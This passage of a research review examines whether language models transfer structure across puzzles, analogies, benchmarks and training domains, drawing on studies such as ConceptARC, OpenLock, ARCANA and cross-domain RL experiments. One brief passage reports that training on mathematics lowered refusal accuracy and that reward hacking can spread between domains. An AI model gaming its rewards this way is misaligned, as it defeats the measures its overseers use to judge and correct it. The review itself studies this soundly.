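| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.0% | 71.7% | 67.1% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.9% | 43.2% | 41.0% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.8% | 41.6% | 35.7% | 66.2% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled everything correctly in 89% of the questions but chose the wrong story in more than a quarter of those. In one such question, the picture showed a set of cubbyholes, an example of tiling. The matching story repeated one sentence template, but the model chose a story in which two speakers alternate.

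However, the labelling questions name and describe the four patterns, while the matching question leaves the model to work out which relation matters. When the researchers told the models which pattern the picture showed, GPT-5.5 chose the right story 87.1% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 96.2%. Much of the difficulty may therefore be in identifying the relevant relation rather than in understanding the stories.

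Some pictures also show more than one pattern. When GPT-6 Astra reviewed the pictures without knowing the intended answers, it chose the intended pattern alone for 39.0% of them and accepted several patterns for another 45.2%. A match scored as wrong may therefore rest on a relation that the picture and story share. But ambiguity does not seem to explain the whole gap between GPT-5.5's direct choices and the program's comparison of its labels. In the 14.8% of questions where the reviewer found only the intended pattern in the picture and in every story, the direct choices were right 83.9% of the time and the label comparison 96.8%. This is only about 31 questions, so the size of the remaining gap is uncertain.

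A correct match in GEB-Bench shares the picture's structure but not its subject matter. Unlike a crossed design, the benchmark doesn't systematically vary surface resemblance, so it cannot measure how much a misleading resemblance would sway the models.

### Items the model may have seen in training

A model can also succeed because its training data contained the test items or their solutions, which is a concern for ARC. Beger and colleagues note in the PotARCin study that o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly trained on ARC's public training puzzles, and they expect that other leading models were similarly exposed.

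One way to test this is to change an existing puzzle's surface features while keeping its structure. In a preliminary experiment, researchers from the ConceptARC rule study replaced the ten digits in ARC's public evaluation puzzles with symbols such as "!" and "&". GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from about 79% to 65%, and from about 23% to 15% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The researchers concluded that training on ARC had overfitted the model to the usual digits.

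The symbols may also be harder for a model to work with. A second crossed design could separate the two explanations by presenting old and new puzzles in both digits and symbols. If symbols are harder, switching from digits to symbols should lower accuracy about equally on both sets. If the model remembers the old puzzles, the switch should lower accuracy more on the old set.

Another check is to write new items. The eight models that Mondorf and colleagues tested averaged 54.39% on the original ConceptARC and 31.18% on the new puzzles, although the researchers judged the new ones to be no harder. This gap is consistent with the models having seen the originals, but the new puzzles also differ in other ways. On counting puzzles, Qwen3.5-27B fell from 91.11% to 33.30%. The original puzzles mostly show the count as separate bars, while the new ones draw it as stripes over the existing grid.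 The small network trained from scratch, which had never seen the original puzzles, got only 5.27% of the new counting grids right, so at least some of the drop is probably due to difficulty.

The PotARCin study has the same problem. On 50 new puzzles, the five models passed all five tests in only 1% to 8% of cases, but the researchers estimate that these puzzles are harder than the original ARC set.

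In a crossed design, familiar items can hide transfer as well as produce results that look like it. If a model has memorized the solution to Duncker's tumour problem, it will succeed whichever of the four stories it reads, so the structure effect will be close to zero even if the model is very good at transfer. A high success rate in the group without a story would reveal this problem.

### Are unintended rules wrong?

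Any finite set of examples fits many rules, so it seems unfair to mark a model down for finding one the designers didn't intend. Beger and colleagues likewise say they don't consider unintended rules incorrect.

Even human experts can disagree about what a set of examples implies. In one ARC puzzle, each row of a 3×3 grid has one gray cell, whose position determines the row's new color. Two research projects wrote programs to generate more examples, using different rules that both fit the originals. One kept the 3×3 grid, while the other allowed wider grids, divided each row into three regions, and chose the color based on which region contained the gray cell.

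Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a strategy unlike a human one cannot show real competence. They give the example of a model that learns a general method of addition that people don't use. That model can still add because its method is general, whereas a model that has memorized a long list of sums cannot.

By this standard, some unintended rules are still worse than the intended ones. In one puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude Sonnet 4 identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This rule worked for all the examples and would have worked for every test grid in the puzzle, but it would fail if a sparse shape lay on top of a dense one. A test can expose such a rule by including cases where it and the intended rule give different answers, as moving the coin did in CoinRun. If two rules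 agree on every possible grid, no test that checks only answers can distinguish them, and there is little reason to call either one wrong.

Someone still has to decide which answer is correct when the rules disagree. *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026), a related benchmark, uses the rule that is most natural to people. This makes the test partly a measure of agreement with people, which is a drawback if the aim is to measure abstraction alone. But a test of goal generalization should measure agreement, because the question is whether a system pursues the goal its designers intended.

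People sometimes miss the intended rule too. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 75 ARC puzzles to 260 people, who solved about 90% of them in a supervised experiment and 80% in a larger online one. Many participants gave the same wrong answers, which suggests that they had inferred the same unintended rules. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against testing language models against an inflated picture of human ability, a bias that the philosopher Cameron Buckner named "anthropofabulation".

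A fair comparison therefore needs people to take the same test under similar conditions. The ConceptARC study didn't meet this standard, because people saw pictures while the models' best results came from text. People given tables of digits might have used some of the same shortcuts. Differences in preparation also matter. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people did better than language models on sentences with several nested clauses, but the people had received training and feedback, while the models had received no examples. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

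## Do language models transfer structure between situations given in a prompt?

In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, solved letter-string puzzles (if abc changes to abd, ijk changes to ijl) better than college students. The result suggested that a language model could learn analogical reasoning from ordinary text, without special training.

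But few sequences are as common in training text as the alphabet. Damian Hodel and Jevin West shuffled the alphabet to see whether GPT-3 depended on the usual order, and its accuracy fell. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave people and several GPT models puzzles using the ordinary alphabet, shuffled alphabets, and made-up alphabets of symbols. The models solved about 60% of the ordinary puzzles, somewhat fewer than people did. The models did much worse with shuffled letters and had great difficulty with symbols, while people did well with both.

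Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in 2024 that GPT-4 could solve puzzles in altered alphabets if it wrote and ran code to work out each letter's position. On this view, the model could identify the analogy but had trouble counting along an unfamiliar sequence. Lewis and Mitchell's results partly counter this explanation, because the models were usually right when asked which letter came before or after another in each made-up alphabet. But a model that can take one such step may still make mistakes when a puzzle combines several.

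### From letters to symbols

Mitchell later joined a study that added children to the comparison. In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) tested 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults, and four then-current models. Each model took the test about 55 times with slightly different letters.

People and models solved five puzzles in the Latin alphabet, then puzzles with the same rules in the Greek alphabet (near transfer) and in an arbitrary list of symbols (far transfer). One Latin puzzle was "if a b changes to a c, what does g h change to?", with the answer g i. In the symbol version, `* @` changed to `* %`, so `~ $` had to change to `~ {`. The researchers showed both groups the symbols in order.

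The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o did much better than the children on puzzles in the Latin alphabet, but much worse on puzzles in unfamiliar symbols. The children found the puzzles hard, but no harder with the symbols.

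Stevenson and colleagues then tested the rules one at a time. The models could repeat a symbol in any alphabet, which doesn't require knowing the order. With the symbol list, they did poorly on rules that required the previous symbol or the one two places ahead. Yet when the researchers asked only for a symbol's neighbours, Claude 3.5 did well in all three alphabets. It could identify the neighbours but didn't reliably use them in the analogy. Similarly, models in GEB-Bench labelled two patterns correctly and then failed to match them.

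Some of the models' errors were defensible answers. If a b changes to a c, the rule could be "replace the last letter with c", which turns g h into g c. People never gave this kind of literal answer, but the models did 5% to 21% of the time. The researchers marked these answers as wrong, which may have exaggerated the drop in the unfamiliar alphabets. GPT-4o averaged 65% across all three alphabets, 20 points below its Latin score, and 13% of its answers were literal. Those answers would explain at most 13 of the 20 points, even if they all came from the Greek and symbol puzzles, while Gemma's literal answers could explain nearly its whole drop.

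A more serious limitation is that the researchers capped each answer at ten tokens (words or pieces of words), so the models could not work through a puzzle in writing before answering, as newer reasoning models do. The results are good evidence that these four models could not transfer the rules reliably when they had to answer immediately. They don't show what the same models could have done with space to count, and GPT-4's success with code suggests that the extra space might have made a large difference.

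### Levers and doors

In OpenLock, the door puzzle used earlier to explain the improvement ratio, solvers have to discover the structure by acting. Each room has seven levers, four of which matter. An attempt is two lever moves and a push on the door, and solvers get 30 attempts to find all three solutions.

The levers follow one of two layouts. In the common-cause layout, one lever releases three others, and any of those three unlocks the door. In the common-effect layout, any of three levers releases a fourth, which unlocks the door.

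Xiang and colleagues first measured how many attempts four models needed without help. They then started new runs and gave each model a written list of the three solutions to another room with the same layout but different lever positions. The human figures come from an older experiment.

| | Attempts without a source | Attempts with a source | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.66 | 13.85 | 33.0% |
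| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.08 | 7.33 | 19.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.74 | 12.92 | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.35 | 17.32 | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.77 | 17.43 | −10.5% |

Only people and Gemini improved by a statistically significant amount. Claude improved almost as much as Gemini, but its runs varied more. The reported statistics imply a 95% range of roughly −3% to 39% for Claude, so it may have improved as much as people or not at all. For GPT-5.2, the range is about −29% to 8%, which rules out an improvement as large as people's.

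People needed 4.99 attempts to find their first solution in the new room instead of 8.97. No model needed significantly fewer attempts for its first solution, but Gemini and DeepSeek needed fewer for their second. Gemini's attempts fell from 3.30 to 1.13, and DeepSeek's fell from 7.52 to 5.57.

Xiang and colleagues conclude that people carry an abstract structure into a new room, while models can use the structure only after they find a solution in that room, which connects the two. They call this difference qualitative.

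Gemini's second solutions are still strong evidence of transfer, because they took only 1.13 attempts on average, close to the minimum of one. Depending on the layout, the solutions in its prompt all had the same first lever or all had the same second lever. After finding one solution in the new room, Gemini seems to have used this pattern to keep the right lever and change the other.

The human head start is also hard to interpret, because people and models prepared in very different ways. In the original experiment, reported in *Human Causal Transfer* (Edmonds, Kubricht and colleagues, 2018), the transfer groups played six practice rooms with three working levers before they entered a room with four. They learned the controls and the general nature of the game along with the layout, while the models only read a list of solutions.

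Practice could also teach people a shortcut based on color. The working levers were always gray and the others white, and *Theory-based Causal Transfer* (Edmonds, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes this as something players should learn. A player can choose a first and a second lever in 42 ways from all seven, but in only 12 ways from the four gray ones. Three pairs work in either case, so someone who tried pairs at random without repeating any would need an average of 10.75 attempts to find a solution among the 42 and 3.25 among the 12. Knowing the color rule could therefore give players a large head start even if they knew nothing about the layout. It probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because new players could also soon notice that white levers never move. The models had less chance to use such a shortcut, because Xiang and colleagues varied the colors between rooms.

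People transferred the layout itself. In the 2018 experiment, those who had practised on the matching layout needed fewer attempts in the final room than those who had practised on the other layout. Both groups knew the controls and the colors, so this comparison isolates the effect of structure much better than the 33% figure. Xiang and colleagues did not run this comparison on the models, so structure may not account for all of Gemini's improvement.

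Gemini also had less room to improve at the start. Without any source, it found its first solution in 4.75 attempts, slightly fewer than people needed after six practice rooms.

Xiang and colleagues give a second reason to think the models lack an abstract structure: the models did better on one layout than the other, while people did equally well on both. But the 2018 paper reports that people also found the common-effect layout harder, both after several rooms of practice and in the transfer test. Uneven performance on the two layouts therefore doesn't distinguish models from people.

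In the experiment, four models from around the end of 2025 made less use of a written example than people made of hands-on practice. This is weak evidence of a difference in kind between the models and people.

### Puzzles based on the real world

Letter-string puzzles and OpenLock both give the solver the source of the analogy. Chen and colleagues designed ARCANA so that solvers have to think of the source themselves. Its 200 puzzles use colored grids like those in ARC, but the rules come from things such as melting ice, gears, fireworks and cats.

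In one puzzle, teal cells stand for ice, red cells for hot water and blue cells for cold water. The ice melts only where it touches hot water, and the amount of cold water at the end equals the amount of ice and hot water combined. The solver sees a few examples that don't mention ice or water. Someone who thinks of melting already has a set of relations to try.

Chen and colleagues gave the puzzles to 80 undergraduates, who got 58.4% of their answers exactly right on a single attempt. GPT-5.2 solved 48.3% of the puzzles, Gemini 3 Pro 29.2%, Grok 4.1 Fast 18.7% and Claude Opus 4.5 7.2%. The ten-point gap between people and GPT-5.2 understates the human advantage, because the models had 12 attempts at each puzzle, spread over different prompts, and got credit if any attempt succeeded.

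Some failures were slips in filling in the grid. Counting answers with minor slips as correct raises Gemini's score to 43.1% and people's to 69.0%. The researchers left each model at its default reasoning setting, so the scores may be well below what the models could have achieved. One author graded all the answers by hand, although strict scoring leaves little room for judgment.

It is less clear how much the scores depend on analogy. People who described a suitable real-world analogy were more likely to get the grid right, with a correlation of 0.39. The models showed a similar pattern on pulley puzzles. Gemini always named a suitable analogy and solved 67%, while GPT-5.2 never named one and solved none.

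This fits the idea that GPT-5.2 failed to retrieve the source, but solvers could also have worked out the rule from the grids first and then recognized what it resembles. One puzzle is based on Kepler's second law, under which the line from a planet to the sun sweeps out equal areas in equal times. A solver who notices that the number of purple cells stays the same can find the answer without thinking of planets. Only one of the six people who tried this puzzle solved it. Telling half the solvers what each puzzle represents would help settle the question, as hints did in the fortress experiments.

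Chen and colleagues tried to help models find analogies. In their system, one model proposes real-world sources for an analogy, and another turns the resulting rules into code. The system then tests the code on the examples and revises it. It solved several puzzles that models had not solved with ordinary prompts. Since the system combines suggested analogies with code and repeated checking, the improvement doesn't show which of these was missing before.

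### What models choose to carry over

In an experiment on product design, language models were less attached to surface features than people were when both were free to choose what to transfer, although the letter puzzles might suggest the opposite. *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* describes the experiment, in which researchers asked people and models to invent a feature for an everyday product by borrowing a property from a randomly chosen source, such as a cactus for a backpack.

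The seven models were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. They produced 700 ideas, and 70 people produced another 700 from the same pairs. The study's first author scored each idea from 1, for borrowing only appearance, to 5, for borrowing only a mechanism or a way of organizing something.

People's ideas clustered near the low end and the models' near the high end. When asked to design a car inspired by a pickle, many people suggested green paint with grooves and bumps, while a model suggested tiny capsules of brine that would seal scratches. For the backpack, people proposed thorns to deter thieves, and a model proposed spines that collect drinking water from the air.

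The scoring depends on one person's judgment, which is a weakness because the categories are partly subjective. An automatic check of the wording found a difference in the same direction, but a much less striking one. On a scale of how strongly words evoke the senses and bodily movement, people's ideas averaged 3.11 and the models' 3.07. When neither group had a source to borrow from, the models' ideas averaged higher.

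People may have put in less effort than the models. To test this, the researchers told several models to answer like a lazy person. The ideas became shorter but still mostly borrowed mechanisms. When the researchers told the models to answer like an artist interested in appearance, they proposed green cars. So the models could transfer either appearance or function, but usually transferred function. People may also be able to transfer either one, since the instructions did not ask for a mechanism. The experiment measures what each group tends to transfer, which can differ from what it can transfer.

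A model may also remember an analogy instead of constructing one. Engineers had already studied how cactus spines collect water from fog, and pretraining text probably describes their work. Random pairings make recall less likely overall, but a model could still have recalled any particular idea.

A random source made people's ideas more original than a prompt to solve an unmet user need did, but it did not help the models on average. It did help the two models with the most original ideas, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, when the source-product pair was in the more distant half. These models could use distant sources, but originality ratings alone don't show that they transferred structure correctly.

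The tasks also differ in how exact the transfer has to be. A backpack that collects water only has to sound plausible, whereas one wrong symbol makes the answer to a letter puzzle incorrect. Models that readily pick out a useful relation may still make mistakes when applying it step by step, which would reconcile the two results.

### Evidence from newer models

More recent models are far better at working out the rules of unfamiliar situations. ARC-AGI-3, a 2026 benchmark, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it.

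In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra had scored up to 99.9%. The model used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. It turned the games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of what was happening.

The score depended heavily on the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. The 99.9% came with a harness that preserved the model's earlier reasoning from one step to the next. With the standard harness, in which the model could keep only the notes it chose to write, its best score was 62.7%. The amount of reasoning also mattered. At a medium reasoning setting, the model scored 38.6% with the standard harness.

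An older model improved in a similar way. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose when it could retain its reasoning and compact long records of its play. It then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

These differences suggest that the earlier experiments may have missed abilities the models already had, because of the ten-token limit on letter strings and the default reasoning settings in ARCANA. The low scores do not establish fixed limits on what language models can do, particularly now that stronger models exist.

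Success of this kind is not confined to the largest companies' models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) presents a system that scored 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard and 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2's, using an openly available model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. While playing, the system saved rules it had confirmed, hypotheses it had rejected and reusable scripts in files it could consult later. Frieder attributes the scores to a combination of many design and training choices, so these files are only part of the explanation.

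ARC-AGI-3 is weaker evidence about far transfer because the levels of a game usually share their appearance as well as their rules. A high score shows that a model can discover structure and reuse it in later levels of the same game, but not whether learning one game would help it with another that had the same rules and looked completely different.

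## Does training in one domain improve a model in structurally similar domains?

When a model reads the fortress story in its prompt and then solves the tumour problem, its weights stay the same, and the next conversation starts without the story. Training changes the weights, so what a model learns in training stays available in every later conversation. Goals and habits acquired in training also persist in the weights, so transfer from training is more relevant to goal generalization than transfer within a prompt.

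Models can generalize differently from facts in a prompt than from the same facts in training data. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two using facts about invented people and things. In one test, each sentence named a fictional celebrity and then described them, and the model had to give the name when shown the description. With all the sentences in its prompt, Gemini 1.5 Flash got nearly every question right. After fine-tuning on the same sentences, it got almost none right, and it kept choosing names that had appeared as answers in training. Fine-tuning worked better when the facts belonged to a larger connected structure, perhaps because other facts then supported the reversed one. The researchers largely closed the gap between the two methods by having a model write out inferences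 from the sentences in its prompt and adding those inferences to the fine-tuning data.

Learning from the prompt does not always have this advantage. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) used both methods to teach 18 openly available models artificial languages, which are sets of symbol strings that follow a made-up grammar. Models were better at recognizing new strings from the same language after fine-tuning. On other languages, the two methods worked equally well, and both succeeded only when the new language was close to the one the model had learned. Results from the prompt also depended on which tokens made up the language, a surface feature that made little difference to fine-tuning.

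### What training on mathematics does to other skills

Developers often train models on mathematics because a program can check the answers. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, proposed the Transferability Index to measure how far the gains extend to other tasks. For each benchmark, they divide the change in a model's score by its score before training. They then average these relative gains within each group of benchmarks and compare the groups:

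Transferability Index = (average relative gain on other tasks / average relative gain in mathematics) × 100

A positive index means the other tasks improved too, and an index of 100 means their relative improvement was as large as that in mathematics.

The table shows one case in which the researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics with reinforcement learning. The last four benchmarks cover skills such as following instructions and answering questions in conversation.

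| Benchmark | Before | After | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 328% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 9.3 | 38.0 | 309% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 45% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 27.9 | 33.8 | 21% |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 28.2 | 182% |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 74.0 | 9% |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 70.0 | 1% |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 40.7 | 14% |

The average gain is 175.9% in mathematics and 51.6% on the other tasks, so the index is 29.3. Most of the gain on the other tasks comes from CoQA, where the model's initial score was very low. Without CoQA, the index would be about 5.

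Huan and colleagues also fine-tuned the same model on worked solutions to the same problems, written by a larger model. This raised its average mathematics score from 27.7 to 49.8, almost as high as the 53.8 reached with reinforcement learning. But its average on the non-reasoning tasks fell from 45.7 to 21.1 (an index of −41.2), while reinforcement learning raised it to 53.2. An audit of more than 20 existing models showed a similar difference between the two training methods, although those models also differed in many other ways. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) likewise found that a model improved on standard mathematical reasoning benchmarks with reinforcement learning but not with imitation.

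The index can be misleading when a starting score or the gain in mathematics is small. Another model in the study, fine-tuned on solutions without extended reasoning, had an index of 741.5 on other reasoning tasks. Its average relative gain in mathematics was only 18%, and its score on the planning benchmark ACPBench rose from 10.7 to 69.3. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured an ACPBench score of 54.3 for the same starting model. Using that starting score and changing nothing else would lower the index to about 20.

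Their own experiment casts doubt on any general rule about reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on 8 of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, though some of the changes were tiny. The table shows scores before and after training.

| Benchmark | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
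| MATH500 | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| ToolUse | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |

Something other than model family may explain the difference between Gemma and Qwen. Gemma had already been instruction-tuned, while Qwen was a base model and had more to gain from learning to answer questions at all. Gemma also improved much less at mathematics, so it had less improvement to transfer.

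Refusal accuracy fell on two safety benchmarks, by 8 points for Qwen and 1 to 2 points for Gemma. Training on mathematics can therefore change a model's behavior as well as its skills. Reward hacking can also spread between domains.

Fine-tuning on worked solutions was again more damaging. Gemma got worse on all 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. Some of this damage may be superficial. Both fine-tuned models scored exactly 0.0 on a science benchmark, which looks more like a failure to give usable answers than a complete loss of knowledge. Answers on that benchmark were limited to 4,096 tokens, so a model that had learned to write long solutions could run out of space. Qwen's fine-tuned version also beat its reinforcement-learning version on GPQA-Diamond, by 56.1 to 47.3.

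Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain these mixed results with a theory in which a model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Suppose that on a new problem a model would search exhaustively 50% of the time, work backwards 30% of the time, and guess and check 20% of the time. Suppose also that training on similar problems rewarded the first two strategies equally. In the theory's idealized limit, guessing and checking disappears and the other two strategies stay in the same ratio, rising to 62.5% and 37.5%. The model gets better at the new problem if the problem requires exhaustive search, but can no longer solve it if the problem requires guessing and checking.

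After training, the average number of distinct strategies Qwen used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, measured on 240 questions with 16 attempts each. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the original model's 16 attempts. Some of these strategies may be new, or the original model may have used them too rarely for them to appear in 16 attempts.

### Which domains benefit from which

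In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of a model on each of six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (mostly predicting a program's output without running it) and questions about tables. They then tested every copy on all six. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved after training on other domains, but performance in logic, simulation and tables improved little unless the model was trained on them directly. The pattern was similar for models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights.

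The researchers suggest that pretraining explains the difference. Pretraining data includes a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so reinforcement learning on almost any domain can bring out skills that models already have in those subjects. Shared structure would not obviously predict this pattern, because writing a program and predicting its output seem closely related.

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar asymmetry with Qwen3-4B-Base. The table shows how many percentage points the model gained on each test after reinforcement learning on each domain.

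| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

The logic problems are about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. Training on them raised mathematics performance by 24.2 points, almost as much as training on mathematics did. The two domains have no obvious shared structure that would explain this.

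Some of these gains may come only from better-formatted answers. The science test, GPQA, offers four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. The model started at around 10%, probably because it often failed to give an answer in the expected form. It reached 19.6% after training on mathematics and 21.5% after training on logic, both worse than guessing. These two gains are therefore poor evidence of better scientific reasoning.

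The order of training also mattered. A model trained on mathematics and then science scored 83.3% on mathematics and 40.8% on science. A model trained in the opposite order scored 77.8% and 25.4%. Its science score had been 38.3% before it trained on mathematics, so the mathematics training undid almost half of its gain in science. With three domains, training on logic, then mathematics, then science gave an average of 69%, compared with 56% for the reverse order. Mixing all three from the start gave 72%.

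The difficulty of the training problems can also affect transfer. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained a model on harder mathematics problems, it scored 5.9 points higher on AIME 2024 than after training on a mixed set, but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval, a fairly easy programming test.

A model can become very good at one domain without improving in others. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), a model trained on one marketplace game became very good at it, but its average score on five other social tasks barely changed. Training on either of two games about allocating goods did improve performance on the other, as their shared structure would suggest. *Donors and Recipients* (Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer across 11 languages and four benchmarks and found that it worked best when the task stayed the same and only the language changed.

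*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to predict how a computer terminal responds to commands. Its predictions also improved in software engineering (from 52.0 to 63.5), search (20.2 to 32.0), and tool calls (53.5 to 58.5). The paper attributes these gains to general knowledge about how environments behave, such as how errors propagate. But the gains emerged within the first 10 training steps, so the model may mainly have been learning what a good prediction looks like.

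None of these grids controls for what the domains have in common. Mathematics and science questions may share relational structure, but they also share vocabulary and answer formats, and both are common in pretraining data. In *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026), a grid of nine planning domains showed only one notable case of transfer, from a ferry puzzle to a logistics puzzle, which the paper attributes to their shared transport vocabulary. Separating the effects of structure from those of surface features would take a crossed design, which varies the two independently.

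### The same procedure in prose, graphs and code

In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) wrote the same scheduling problems in three ways, which kept the procedure fixed. In one problem, preparing a salad takes 30 minutes, making the dressing takes 10, and combining and serving them takes 5. The first two steps can happen at the same time, so the shortest possible time is 35 minutes.

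In the graph version, each step is a point, links show which steps must come first, and the model must find the longest path from start to finish. This path is the slowest chain of steps, which sets the total time. In the code version, the model is given a Python function that finds the longest path and must state the function's output.

The researchers trained small models from three families on one version and tested them on all three versions. Practice on graphs or code did not reliably help with prose under any of the four training methods. After training on graphs, one model added up the times for all the steps of a fishing trip and answered 85 minutes. The right answer was 80, because buying a fishing pole and buying bait could overlap.

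This is stronger evidence about structural transfer than a grid of benchmark scores. If a model had learned the procedure independently of how the problems were presented, it should have improved on the prose problems, since they required the same calculation.

The versions still differ in what the solver has to notice. In the graph version, the task is to find the longest path, and the code version supplies the algorithm. In the prose version, the task is to find the shortest time, and the solver has to realize that this means finding the longest path. Training on graphs or code gives no practice at this step, so the transfer may have failed there. In the fortress experiments, many people likewise needed a hint before they used a solution they already knew.

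Practice on graphs did help when followed by training on prose. The table shows how a small Qwen model performed on new prose problems after 80 steps of reinforcement learning.

| Training | Correct on prose |
|---|---|
| Graphs, then prose (40 steps each) | 78.2% |
| Prose only (80 steps) | 69.8% |
| Prose, then graphs (40 steps each) | 43.1% |

The model trained first on graphs and then on prose did better than the one trained only on prose, so it must have learned something from the graphs that helped with prose. The reverse order may have done poorly partly because of forgetting, since that model had just trained on graphs for 40 steps when it was tested on prose. Code was a much worse starting point than graphs, as training on code and then prose gave 38.2%, compared with 53.8% for the prose training alone.

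Lin and colleagues interpret successful transfer as a form of analogy. They found that a model's accuracy on a test problem correlated slightly more with how similar the problem was to its closest structural matches in training than with how many similar problems the model had learned. For the model trained on graphs and then prose, the correlations were 0.265 and 0.245. This difference is too small to show that analogy explains the transfer better, because there were 225 test problems and each figure was the highest of several the researchers calculated.

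*Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) found a similar barrier between symbols and sentences. A mechanism for repeated computation, trained on rows of symbols, barely transferred to the same computations written as sentences until the model also trained on sentences. In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026), however, training first on structured symbols helped models learn to predict ordinary text more efficiently, but did not reliably improve their scores on language benchmarks.

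### Learning to handle longer problems

A small model that learns to add numbers of up to 16 digits usually fails on longer ones. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on longer examples of a related task would help. They trained small networks from scratch on both addition with up to 16 digits and subtraction with up to 32. The networks could then add numbers longer than any they had added in training, often up to about 32 digits. The researchers call this length generalization transfer.

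Longer inputs alone did not produce this transfer. In a control experiment, the second task looked like addition but only required the networks to copy the first number. The symbols and formatting were equally familiar, but the networks' addition did not improve beyond 16 digits. Benchmark grids lack this kind of comparison, in which the procedure changes while the surface features stay much the same.

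Similar transfer occurred with text and mazes. A network that learned to reverse long strings and to switch the case of their letters became better at doing both at once. Learning to find the shortest path through large mazes also helped with tracing a full search through them, and vice versa. When the network trained on only one of the two helper tasks for addition or for strings, the more closely related one helped more.

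However, networks trained on the same data sometimes generalized well and sometimes did not, depending only on their random starting weights. Transfer was strongest when the two tasks' maximum lengths differed by no more than a factor of two, and it did not extend to lengths that neither task had covered.

The same pattern appeared in SmolLM-360M, a small pretrained language model. Versions from later in pretraining also handled longer additions and mazes better after fine-tuning. Pretraining may therefore supply reusable procedures, although later versions could also be better learners in general.

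The transfer of length generalization is between more similar tasks than the transfer from graphs to prose, since addition and subtraction look alike and the networks were trained on both together. The length generalization experiments show that a shared procedure matters when surface features are similar, while Lin and colleagues' study shows that it may not be enough when they differ.

### A formal account of transfer

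In *TERRA*, Shokri (2026) tries to derive how much error to expect when a model learned in one domain is reused in another. The paper is about systems that predict the results of actions, such as what will happen next in a driving scene, and not about language models specifically. It contains proofs but no experiments.

The account treats each domain as a decision process with states, rewards, and actions that lead from one state to another with certain probabilities. Two domains match exactly if the states and actions of one can be relabeled as those of the other so that every action has the corresponding result and reward. The Tower of Hanoi and its retelling with monsters and globes come close to an exact match.

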